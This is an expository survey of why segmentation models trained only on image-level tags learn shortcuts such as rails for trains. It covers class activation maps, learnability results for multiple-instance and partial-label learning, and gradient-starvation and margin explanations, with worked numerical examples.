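# Shortcut learning from co-occurrence and occlusion in models trained on image-level labels

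## What does an image-level label tell a model, and what does it leave out?

An image-level label, or tag, records that a class of object appears somewhere in an image, but not its position or outline. Researchers use tags to train classifiers, which only have to name what an image contains, and also to train systems that have to locate objects. Using tags to train a system to locate objects is a form of weak supervision, which means training with labels that carry less information than the task requires. It tends to go wrong because the model gets the tag right by responding to something other than the object, or to only a small part of it.

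A photograph tagged "train" shows a locomotive and four carriages on rails at a platform. A model could predict this tag correctly by responding to the whole train, the front of the locomotive alone, the rails, or the edge of the platform. On other photographs, some of these rules would fail. A model that relies on rails would wrongly tag a photograph of empty track, and one that relies on the front of the locomotive would miss a train whose front is behind a wall. The rails and the platform are part of the context, which is everything in the image other than the object of interest. A piece of context that regularly appears with a class is a distractor for that class. The wall is an example of occlusion, in which something in front of an object hides part or all of it.

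An image-level tag can be correct even when little of the object is visible. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) defines the classification task for PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard benchmark of Flickr photographs, as predicting whether an image contains at least one object of a class. *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* (Hays) reproduces the annotation guidelines for the 2011 edition. Annotators skipped an object if less than 10–20% of it was visible and they could not be sure of its class. A tyre alone was not enough for "car", since it might belong to a truck, but feet or a face were enough for "person". Annotators also flagged occluded objects, but they attached the flag to each object's bounding box, so a model trained only on tags gets the same label for a whole train and for one mostly behind a wall.

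Image-level tags contain much less information than the outlines the model has to produce. VOC has twenty classes, so the tags for one image amount to twenty yes-or-no answers. A full outline of the same image, at the 448 by 448 pixels that some of this work uses for training, assigns one of 21 labels to each of 200,704 pixels. People use tags anyway because outlines take so long to draw. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it, and a box is already more work than a tag.

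The rails rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but fail on data that differ from it systematically. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the two classes, the last because the moons are smaller. The network learns location, and its accuracy falls to chance when location no longer predicts the class. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended feature.

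Rails fit this definition well, since they predict trains as long as photographs of empty track are rare. The front of the locomotive fits less well because it is part of the train, and a classifier that relies on it may label nearly every train correctly. But that classifier can't show where the train ends, even in the training photographs. A rule learned from image-level labels can therefore fail when either the photographs or the task changes.

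### From a tag to a score for each position

The usual starting point is a multi-label classifier, a network that takes in an image and puts out one number $z_c$ for each of $C$ classes. It is "multi-label" because one photograph can contain both a train and a person. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each number into a probability. Training then adjusts the network to lower the binary cross-entropy loss, which Chen and Sun (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, give in essentially this form:

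$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[\,y_c \log \sigma(z_c) + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 if the image has the tag for class $c$ and 0 if it does not. For a photograph tagged "train", a train score of 3 means a probability of 0.95 and adds about 0.05 to the sum, while a score of −3 adds about 3.05. Without the tag, a score of 3 adds about 3.05 and a score of −3 adds about 0.05.

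This formula depends on the image only through the scores, so two networks that give every training image the same scores have the same loss, even if they compute those scores from different pixels.

Researchers compute a localisation map to find out which parts of an image a classifier responds to. The map gives each image position a score for how strongly it supports a class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known kind, the class activation map (CAM), which applies to convolutional networks with simple final layers.

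The convolutional layers turn the image into a stack of feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted, and its value $f_d(i,j)$ measures how strongly some visual pattern $d$ shows up around grid position $(i,j)$. Next comes global average pooling, which replaces each map by its mean over all $H \times W$ positions:

$$F_d = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_d(i,j)$$

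This step discards where the pattern was. A linear layer then forms the class score as a weighted sum of the means, $z_c = \sum_d w_{cd}F_d$, with weights $w_{cd}$ that the network learned in training. (The constant term that such layers often have is left out; Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and found that it hardly mattered.)

Pooling and the linear layer are both just sums, so they can trade places without changing the result:

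$$z_c = \sum_d w_{cd}\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_d(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_d w_{cd}\,f_d(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

$M_c(i,j) = \sum_d w_{cd} f_d(i,j)$ is the class activation map. The class score is the average of this map, so each value divided by $HW$ is that position's contribution to the score. Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of a mean, which changes only the scale. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image. Chen and Sun describe a version that also sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value, so that every map runs from 0 to 1.

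A made-up example shows how little the tag constrains the map. In a 14 by 14 grid of 196 positions, the train covers 49, and the map has the value 20 at each of those and 0 everywhere else. The class score is 49 × 20 / 196 = 5, which gives a probability of 0.993. The score is still 5 if the same values are at 49 positions of rail instead, or if the map has the value 98 at ten positions on the front of the locomotive and 0 everywhere else (10 × 98 / 196 = 5). The loss on this photograph is the same in all three cases.

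Averaging favours the whole object somewhat, but only weakly. Zhou and colleagues argued that every low-scoring position lowers the mean, so a network gains by finding all the parts that identify the object, whereas a network that took the maximum over positions would gain only from the best one. But the formula doesn't cap the values, so a few very high ones can produce the same mean as many moderate ones, as in the ten-position map.

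Each grid position in the rearranged formula depends on a patch of the image, its field of view. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, therefore treat $M_c(i,j)$ as the output of a patch classifier whose training compares only the average over all patches with the tag. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items and a positive label means that at least one item in the group is positive. Here the image is the group and the patches are the items.

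A model can learn much more about individual patches from a negative label than from a positive one. If a photograph correctly lacks the "train" tag, none of its patches shows a train. If it has the tag, at least one patch shows a train, but the label doesn't identify which. Everingham and Winn count 544 photographs containing a train among the 11,540 in VOC's training and validation sets for classification. The other 11,000 or so can help a model rule out rails as the object tagged "train" only if some of them show rails.

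According to Choe and colleagues, the patch score approximates the probability that the image has the tag, given the patch. This differs from the probability that the patch itself shows part of a train. For a patch of rail, the first probability can be high while the second is zero.

### From the map to an outline

Weakly supervised segmentation means learning to label every pixel from weak labels. Here, those are image-level tags alone unless stated otherwise. Most of this work builds on class activation maps (CAMs). In July 2026, *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* described CAMs and their variants as still the most widely used mechanism for weak localisation. It listed coarse resolution and partial coverage among their faults.

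*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes the standard three-stage procedure. Researchers first train a classifier on tags and compute its CAMs. They then refine the maps into object outlines called pseudo-masks. Finally, they train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks as if a human annotator had drawn them.

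The simplest form of the second stage is a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues, who wanted boxes rather than outlines, kept every position above 20% of the map's maximum. Even this can remove areas that the network responded to. If the front of a locomotive scores 98, the cut-off is 19.6, and carriages that score 15 are lost.

More elaborate versions correct the map first. *Learning Pixel-level Semantic Affinity with Image-level Supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2018) trains a second network to predict which neighbouring pixels belong to the same class, then uses those predictions to spread scores among pixels of the same class. It enlarges the revised maps and sharpens their edges with a conditional random field, which favours the same label for nearby pixels of similar colour. Each pixel is then labelled with the class, or background, that scores highest there. Any ordinary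 segmentation model can be trained on these labels.

An error in the first map has several chances to be reinforced along this route and few to be corrected. Chen and Sun explain that the second network in that method learns from pairs of pixels whose labels come from the first map. If the map scores rails and carriages alike, those pairs teach the network to group them together. The segmentation network is then trained on outlines that include rails as part of the train. *A Survey on Label-efficient Deep Image Segmentation* (2022) treats this last stage as learning from noisy labels, which is accurate but incomplete, because "noise" suggests errors that cancel out. Isolated errors may well average out over thousands of images, but if rails count as train in most of the train photographs, a segmentation network lowers its loss by reproducing that pattern. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Literature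 Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement*, similarly conclude that repairs made after the map exists are sensitive to noise in the first map and cannot deal with spurious correlations.

Some methods merge the stages by training the classifier and the segmenter together on a shared network, but the segmenter still depends on the classifier for its pseudo-masks.

### Benchmarks and the two failures

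Most of the experiments use VOC 2012 or COCO. The VOC 2012 segmentation set has 1,464 training and 1,449 validation photographs with human-drawn outlines, and any pixel outside its twenty classes, such as one showing rails, counts as background. Researchers commonly train on an enlarged set of 10,582 images, and methods that learn from image-level labels ignore its outlines. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of 328,000 images of everyday scenes, with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types shown in their natural context. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the 2014 release of COCO, which has 80 object classes plus background, with 82,081 images for training and 40,137 for validation.

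The usual measure on both is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area of their union. In pixels, that is true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes, including background. It is a useful summary, but it doesn't distinguish predicting too much from predicting too little. Suppose a train fills 1,000 pixels. A prediction that covers the whole train plus 1,000 pixels of rail has an IoU of 0.5, and so does one that covers half the train and nothing else.

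The map can spill onto distractors or cover only part of the object. Lee and colleagues list both failures among the main difficulties of the field, and their title refers to the first. According to Chen and Sun, though, most research on segmentation from image-level labels has focused on the second, by seeking more complete maps.

Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, stated the spilling problem early and clearly. They noticed that models trained on tags consistently fell further behind models trained with full annotation on some classes, such as trains and boats, than on others. One major reason, they argued, was that trains appear with tracks and snowmobiles with snow. They held that image-level tags lack the information to learn the difference reliably, so they asked annotators for a little more. This is clearly true of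 a class that never appears without its distractor. But real collections can include photographs of empty track without the tag "train", which supply some of the missing information. That may not be enough, since Choe and colleagues later proved that, under some conditions, even exact knowledge of how well each kind of patch predicts the tag does not separate object from background.

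## When are tags not enough to tell a train from its rails?

A learner with unlimited tagged photographs would know, for every kind of patch, the exact probability that an image containing that patch is tagged "train". Whether it could separate trains from rails would then depend only on the information in the tags. This leaves aside how a real network behaves on a finite collection.

In the worst case, the tags carry no information that distinguishes the train from the rails. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) gives a counterexample in which every group contains both a positive and a negative item. Every group therefore gets a positive label, and the labels can't show which item is which. Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, describe a milder version that is closer to the case of the train and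 rails. Someone wants to learn what a spoon is from pictures tagged as containing one, but spoons and forks appear in exactly the same pictures. Pictures with neither can rule out plates and tablecloths, but they can't rule out the fork.

Most collections are less extreme and include a few photographs of empty track. It is less obvious whether these are enough.

### Scoring patches by how well they predict the tag

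Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, proved that a learner can fail even when given several advantages. They assumed that every patch shows one of a finite list of cues, and that the cue determines whether the patch belongs to the object. For photographs of ducks, the cues might be a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky and water. The learner is also given the exact probability of the tag for each cue $M$, the posterior $p(Y=1 \mid M)$. It uses this probability as the patch's score and marks every patch that scores at least $\tau$ as part of the object.

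According to their lemma, a cut-off $\tau$ that labels every patch correctly exists if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \geq 1$$

for every object cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and every background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$, leaving aside cases of probability zero.

To prove this, first suppose every object cue has a posterior at least as high as every background cue. If $\tau$ is the highest background posterior, every object cue reaches the cut-off and no background cue exceeds it. Conversely, suppose some $\tau$ separates object from background perfectly. Then every object cue scores at least $\tau$ and every background cue at most $\tau$, so no ratio can be below 1. Choe and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that the posterior has a continuous distribution. With a short list of cues, ties are possible, so the object cues have to score strictly higher.

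Rescaling each map, as most methods do before applying a cut-off, doesn't fix this, because the patches within an image are ranked in the wrong order and rescaling doesn't change that order.

Choe and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show where the order comes from. For feet and water,

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})} \times \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

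An invented collection makes this concrete. Duck images supply 10% of all patches. Feet make up 1% of the patches in duck images and 0.02% of the patches elsewhere. Water makes up 40% and 0.5%. The posterior for feet is

$$p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0002} \approx 0.85$$

and the same calculation for water gives about 0.90. Water is therefore the better predictor of the tag, and no cut-off can include the feet and leave out the water. Now replace some of the other images with photographs of lakes, so that water makes up 2% of the patches outside duck images. Its posterior falls to about 0.69, and the feet score higher.

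| Cue | Share of patches in duck images | Share elsewhere | First share divided by second | p(duck given cue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 1% | 0.02% | 50 | 0.85 |
| Water | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 0.90 |
| Water, with more lakes | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.69 |

The fourth column determines which cue scores higher. The odds that a patch comes from a duck image are the number in that column multiplied by the overall odds, here 1 to 9, which are the same for every cue. In this collection, the order flips once water makes up more than 0.8% of the patches elsewhere.

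How common a cue is within duck images matters less than one might think. In the last row of the table, water is still 40 times as common as feet in duck images, yet feet are the stronger cue. Choe and colleagues are therefore misleading when they describe the failing case as one where duck images show less of the feet than of the water, and illustrate it with duck photographs from Flickr that are mostly lake.

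The formula also suggests two changes to the data, both of which Choe and colleagues propose. One is to add duck images in which the feet are visible. Doubling the share of feet in duck images to 2% raises their posterior to about 0.92, just above that of water. The other is to add images of water without ducks, as in the table. Neither requires drawing outlines, but someone has to know which distractor to look for.

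The lemma concerns perfect labelling, so it doesn't indicate how large the errors will be when the condition fails. Suppose the duck's head and body have a posterior of 0.99 in the original collection. A cut-off of 0.95 then loses only the feet, which are 1% of the patches in duck images. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps the feet but also includes the water, which is 40% of those patches. The same ordering can therefore produce a map that misses part of the object or one that includes its surroundings, depending on the cut-off.

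### How far the lemma reaches

The example is odd because any image that shows a duck's feet contains a duck, and an exact tag would record that. Duck's feet would then never appear outside duck images, so their posterior would be 1, which no background cue could exceed.

So the 0.02% has to come from somewhere else. The feet might belong to geese and look the same as ducks' feet at the scale of a patch. Or annotators might have missed some ducks or deliberately skipped them, as the VOC guidelines allowed when very little of an object was visible. The lemma matters for collections with look-alikes or missing tags, which probably includes most real ones. With exact tags and unmistakable parts, the only thing that can go wrong is a tie, where a background cue also has a posterior of exactly 1, as with the fork and the spoon.

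Doran and Ray proved that when ties are ruled out, a learner can recover accurate labels for individual items from group labels alone, provided the set of rules it chooses from is not too rich. To rule out ties, they assumed that positive items never occur in negative groups, and that every kind of negative item has at least some share $\gamma$ of its appearances in negative groups. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, for example, at least one in ten appearances of every kind of rail patch must be in a photograph without a train.

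The method behind their proof relies on negative labels being certain. It considers only rules that never mark a patch in an untagged photograph as a train, and picks the one that marks the most patches in the tagged photographs. A single photograph of empty track eliminates any rule that marks rails. Among the remaining rules, the method picks one that marks the carriages as well as the locomotive over one that marks only the front of the locomotive. The number of examples that guarantees success grows slightly faster than $1/\gamma$, so learning is still possible when photographs of empty track are rare, but it takes many more examples.

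This result is more hopeful than the lemma, but it depends heavily on exact tags. A single train photograph without the train tag would exclude every rule that correctly marks the train in it. In the duck collection, the same strategy would leave both the feet and the water unmarked, because both appear in untagged images.

An ordinary classifier instead estimates the posterior in the lemma. Doran and Ray proved that this is enough to rank items correctly, since positive items have a posterior of 1 and negative items at most $1-\gamma$. But the tags don't determine $\gamma$, so the correct cut-off is unknown. If 90% of rail patches come from photographs with trains, rails have a posterior of 0.9. A learner that marks everything above 0.5 will mark the rails as train, however many photographs it is trained on.

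Doran and Ray demonstrated this with artificial data. They drew points from two overlapping clouds, divided them into positive and negative with a straight line, and changed the labels of most of the negative points to positive. They then trained a standard linear classifier. With enough data, it scored a randomly chosen positive point above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time. But when 90% of the negative points were mislabelled, its accuracy never reached 50.2%, because it called nearly everything positive.

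They found a similar pattern in photographs of 25 kinds of object, all taken against the same set of backgrounds, so every background could appear with or without the target object. An ordinary classifier, trained by giving each region its image's label, did poorly on accuracy compared with four specialised methods but matched the best of them on ranking.

Localisation from tags has the same problem with the cut-off. Choe and colleagues found that researchers had often chosen theirs by checking results on images where the object's location was known, which uses location information indirectly. They concluded that some location labels are unavoidable.

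The lemma's proof covers only methods that score each patch separately and use nothing except its posterior. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that Choe and colleagues also drew, that no method can correctly localise objects from tags when the condition fails. A method can get around this limit by assuming something about what objects are like. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (2021) lists several such assumptions that researchers have built into their systems, including saliency (the object stands out from its surroundings), objectness (the region looks like an object of some kind) and consistency of appearance across images of a class.

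Any of these could score a duck's feet higher than the water. Water fills the frame and has no outline, so it scores low on both saliency and objectness. But the extra information comes from the assumption, which can be wrong. A saddle, for example, stands out, has a clear outline and looks much the same in every picture. If saddles predicted the tag "horse" better than hooves do, these assumptions would do little to rank hooves above saddles.

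Theory has lagged behind the methods in use. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, noted that most theoretical work still concerned whether an algorithm learns to label groups, and proposed a framework for checking whether a given algorithm can learn to label the items inside them.

### Labels that always come together

In a related problem, each item comes with several labels, only one of which is correct. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, give the example of a captioned news photograph. The caption names everyone in the picture but doesn't match names to faces, so each face has a set of candidate names. If two names always appear together, it is impossible to tell from the captions which person is which.

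Cour and colleagues measure this danger with the ambiguity degree, which is the highest probability, across all items and their correct labels, that a particular wrong label is also among the candidates. When it is 0, every item has only its correct label, as in ordinary supervised learning. When it is 1, at least one item's correct label always comes with the same wrong label, and learning is impossible for that item.

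For values in between, Liu and Dietterich (2014) proved in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* that any ambiguity degree below 1 is enough, as long as the learner's set of possible rules includes a perfect one and is not too complex. Their learner looks for a rule whose guesses always fall inside the candidate set. If the ambiguity degree is 0.9, each wrong guess has at least a one-in-ten chance of falling outside the set, so with enough examples, every seriously wrong rule will make a guess that does.

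The condition seems mild enough to hold in practice. Cour and colleagues tested their method on the television series *Lost*, using screenplays to identify who was in each scene. Most characters shared scenes with a varied group of others. Over 16 episodes, the method misnamed 6% of faces when there were eight characters to choose from and 13% when there were 32.

Liu and Dietterich extended the result to groups of items that share one set of labels. A photograph fits this description if annotators have tagged everything in it, including the rails. Each patch then has one true label, and the image's tags are its candidates. The condition now applies to every pair of labels in both directions, so some photographs must have the tag "train" without "rails", and some must have "rails" without "train". Counting tags shows whether this holds. The theorem also assumes that the appearance of each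 patch depends only on its own label, which is at best roughly true because everything in a photograph shares the same light.

If every train stands on rails, adding photographs of empty track is not enough to tell the two apart. A rule that labels all train patches "rails" always guesses one of the image's tags, so Liu and Dietterich's learner does not rule it out. This rule leaves images tagged "train" with no patch labelled "train". Multiple-instance learning requires at least one patch for each tag, but their learner does not.

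In VOC, nobody tags rails, so the comparison becomes an analogy. If "background" is treated as an extra tag on every photograph, it always accompanies "train", and a rule that calls every patch background never guesses outside the candidate labels. The ambiguity degree of any such collection is therefore 1. Yet Doran and Ray showed that a learner can still succeed if the rails sometimes appear alone and the tags are exact. The requirement that no wrong label always accompanies the right one is therefore a useful test for fully tagged scenes, but it is stricter than necessary for localisation from ordinary tags.

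*Learnability with Partial Labels and Adaptive Nearest Neighbors* (Errandonea, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the most probable label for a single item can, in principle, be recovered from sets of candidate labels. Each possible correct label has a list of probabilities, one for every candidate set that could come with it. Recovery is possible if and only if these lists are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted combination of the others.

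Trains and rails are again an example by analogy. Suppose train patches always come with both tags, while rail patches come with both tags 90% of the time and with "rails" alone the other 10%. The probabilities of "both tags" and "rails alone" are then (1, 0) for train patches and (0.9, 0.1) for rail patches. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the labels are recoverable, even though no train appears without rails. If empty track never appeared either, both lists would be (1, 0), and no amount of data would make the labels recoverable.

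However, the learner needs the lists. Without them, it can't distinguish a kind of rail patch that has both tags 90% of the time from part of a train that annotators sometimes forgot to tag. Errandonea and colleagues consider it highly unrealistic to have such detailed knowledge. Their algorithm instead requires an item's most probable label to also be the one that appears most often among its candidates. Train patches in the example don't meet this requirement, because "train" and "rails" appear equally often.

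### Two attempts to break up co-occurrence

If labels that always occur together are the problem, separating them should help. Two groups of researchers have tried this, with rather different results.

*Weakly Supervised Point Cloud Segmentation via Conservative Propagation of Scene-level Labels* (Xia, Yue and colleagues, 2023) uses S3DIS, a set of 3D scans of 272 rooms. Each scan is a cloud of points, and the task is to assign every point to one of 13 classes. The only training labels were lists of the classes in each room, the equivalent of image-level tags. The training set had 204 rooms, all of which had a floor, a ceiling and walls. A model that swapped the labels "floor" and "ceiling" in every room would therefore have exactly the same loss as a correct one.

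Xia and colleagues picked two rooms at random and removed the floor from one and the ceiling from the other. The mean IoU of a plain CAM model rose from 8.4 to 12.2, and their own method's rose from 29.8 to 33.4. The higher figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6.

That is a large improvement from editing only two of 204 rooms, and it fits the theory in one respect. Before the edit, no amount of similar data could have separated floor from ceiling. Afterwards, one room had a ceiling without a floor and another had a floor without a ceiling, so floor and ceiling met the condition for fully tagged scenes. Every room still had walls, so although one room now had walls without a floor, none had a floor without walls.

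The size of the gain is harder to explain. Xia and colleagues report scores for each class before the edit, and their method was already doing well on floors (89.6) and ceilings (79.4). The original run had evidently matched these names to the right surfaces, although nothing in the labels favoured that over the reverse. The mean over 13 classes rose by 3.6, or about 47 points in total, but perfect scores on floors and ceilings would have added only 31, so at least a third of the improvement must have come from walls or other classes. Perhaps the ambiguity had been disrupting training more generally, since Xia and colleagues describe training on the original labels as unstable. They don't report scores for each class after the edit, though these would help settle the question.

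Most of the gap to full supervision also remained after the edit. Models trained with a label for every point scored 65 to 67 on the same data.

Chan, Hosseini and Plataniotis (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in Different Image Domains*, tried a cruder method on DeepGlobe, a set of satellite images with six types of land cover. Each image covers a large area, so most of the types appear together in more than half of the training images. The researchers ranked the training images by how many labels they had, weighted by how common those labels were overall, then removed the top half and retrained several segmentation methods on the rest.

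The best scores for agriculture, forest and water rose, and in one example image a model separated forest from farmland better. Scores for other classes fell, and the methods' average mIoU dropped from 27.5% to 26.5%.

These results are hard to interpret because removing images both reduced co-occurrence and halved the training set. Chan and colleagues didn't compare this with removing a random half, so we can't tell how much the smaller training set reduced performance. The gains also don't closely match the drops in co-occurrence. Co-occurrence fell clearly for rangeland, forest and water, but Chan and colleagues don't list rangeland among the classes that improved. They do list agriculture, although its co-occurrence hardly changed.

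The two datasets also had different problems. In S3DIS, three labels had identical records, so even the learner with unlimited data would have failed, and two edited rooms supplied information that had been missing. In DeepGlobe, the land types often appeared together but not always, so the original images already contained some of the information needed to separate them. Discarding half of the images removed some of that information.

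## Why does a network learn the rails when the train is in plain view?

Suppose that the tags are exact, every photograph tagged "train" shows the whole train, and some photographs show empty track. The photographs of empty track make it possible to learn that the tag doesn't refer to the rails, whereas tags can't separate spoons from forks if the two always appear together. A network that responded only to trains would get every tag right, so the rails add no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that networks learn shortcuts even in tasks like this. Better predictions on the training data, the usual explanation for shortcuts, can't be the reason here, so the cause must lie in how training arrives at one of the many solutions that fit the data.

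### A classifier with two inputs

A classifier with two inputs shows the effect. The first input is evidence of a train, which is 0.2 if the photograph contains a train and −0.2 if it doesn't. This input is always right, but weak. The second input is evidence of rails, which is 1 or −1 and agrees with the tag in 95% of photographs. Half of the photographs have the tag.

The score is $z = w_{\text{train}}x_{\text{train}} + w_{\text{rails}}x_{\text{rails}}$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, where $y = 1$ for a tagged photograph and $y = -1$ for an untagged one. The margin $yz$ is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence.

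Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds to a weight $w_k$ the average over all photographs of

$$y\,x_k\,\sigma(-yz)$$

The factor $\sigma(-yz)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong answer, so photographs it already gets right with confidence contribute little to the update. The factor starts at 0.5 for every photograph, so the first step adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the train weight and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.45 to the rails weight.

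| Steps | Train weight | Rails weight | Score, train on rails | Score, train without rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 2.03 | −1.82 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 600 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.4 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 48.8 | 1.5 | 11.2 | 8.3 |

For about 600 steps, the classifier gets every train without rails and every empty track wrong, although one of its inputs always matches the label. After that, it classifies everything correctly. The rails weight peaks at about 2.7 and then settles at $\tfrac12\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 1.47$, while the train weight keeps growing logarithmically with the number of steps. The rails contribute 0.29 times as much to the score as the train does after 10,000 steps, and 0.15 times as much after a million. This matters when rails are more prominent than they were in training.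 At 10,000 steps, a photograph of empty track with rail evidence of 4 instead of 1 would still get a positive score for "train".

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition that closely matches the first step. It finds that, early in training, a network learns the shortcut faster than the real feature if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Here the left side is 1 × 0.9 and the right side is 0.2. With rails this strong, the condition would hold even if they agreed with the tag in only 61% of photographs.

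### Slow learning

Without the rails input, the train weight would reach about 6.5 after 100 steps instead of 2.3. The rails slow its growth because they quickly make the classifier confident about 95% of the photographs, which then contribute little to the gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a more exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in an approximation that treats a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features.

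Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated it with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

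Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied how long the early preference for a shortcut lasts. They proved that the shortcut's share of the score shrinks only as fast as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call the imbalance that causes this a statistical skew. To isolate it in real networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates only gave more weight to existing images, but networks trained on the result relied more on the shortcut.

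### Why more training may not help

In the two-input example, the classifier approaches the max-margin classifier as training continues. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It ignores the rails, because any weight on them lowers the margin of the photographs where they indicate the wrong label. Nagarajan and colleagues noted that this makes the behaviour of real networks puzzling, and offered an explanation.

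Real trains, unlike those in the example, don't all look equally train-like, and a larger collection contains more awkward cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating classes of handwritten digits by shape alone took larger weights as the number of images grew. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the context for most images and shape only for the exceptions, which need much smaller weights because there are so few of them. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the context. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

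Their theorem, simplified, is that if the exceptions alone require weights $r$ times as large as the whole collection does, a context feature of ±1 gets a weight of at least $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$. For $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the context then lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which misclassifies any image whose margin was 1.

Puli and colleagues reached a similar result in a different setting, where every object looks the same but the images also contain irrelevant detail. Their linear model has 300 inputs: one of ±1 that always predicts the label correctly, a shortcut of ±10 that does so 90% of the time in training, and 298 of random noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples for up to 50,000 passes. It classified all the training data correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

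The model had used the shortcut to classify most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. In photographs, the noise might be a particular cloud or station sign. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect input when the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is strong enough and there are enough noise inputs. In that case, more training only brings the model closer to the wrong solution. The model had fewer weights than examples, so an oversized network can't explain the failure.

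If large margins are the problem, training for equal margins should help. In the two-input example, a train on rails and a train without rails have the same margin only if the rails weight is zero. Puli and colleagues tested several losses that discourage very large margins on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds, most of them shown against the matching background of water or land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. This supports the explanation, though the models still misclassified about a fifth to a quarter of the pictures in that group.

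### What makes a feature strong

So far we have assumed that the rails are "strong". One possible reason is that they are simpler to recognise than the train. The tendency to learn the simplest feature is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone, where fewer pieces means simpler.

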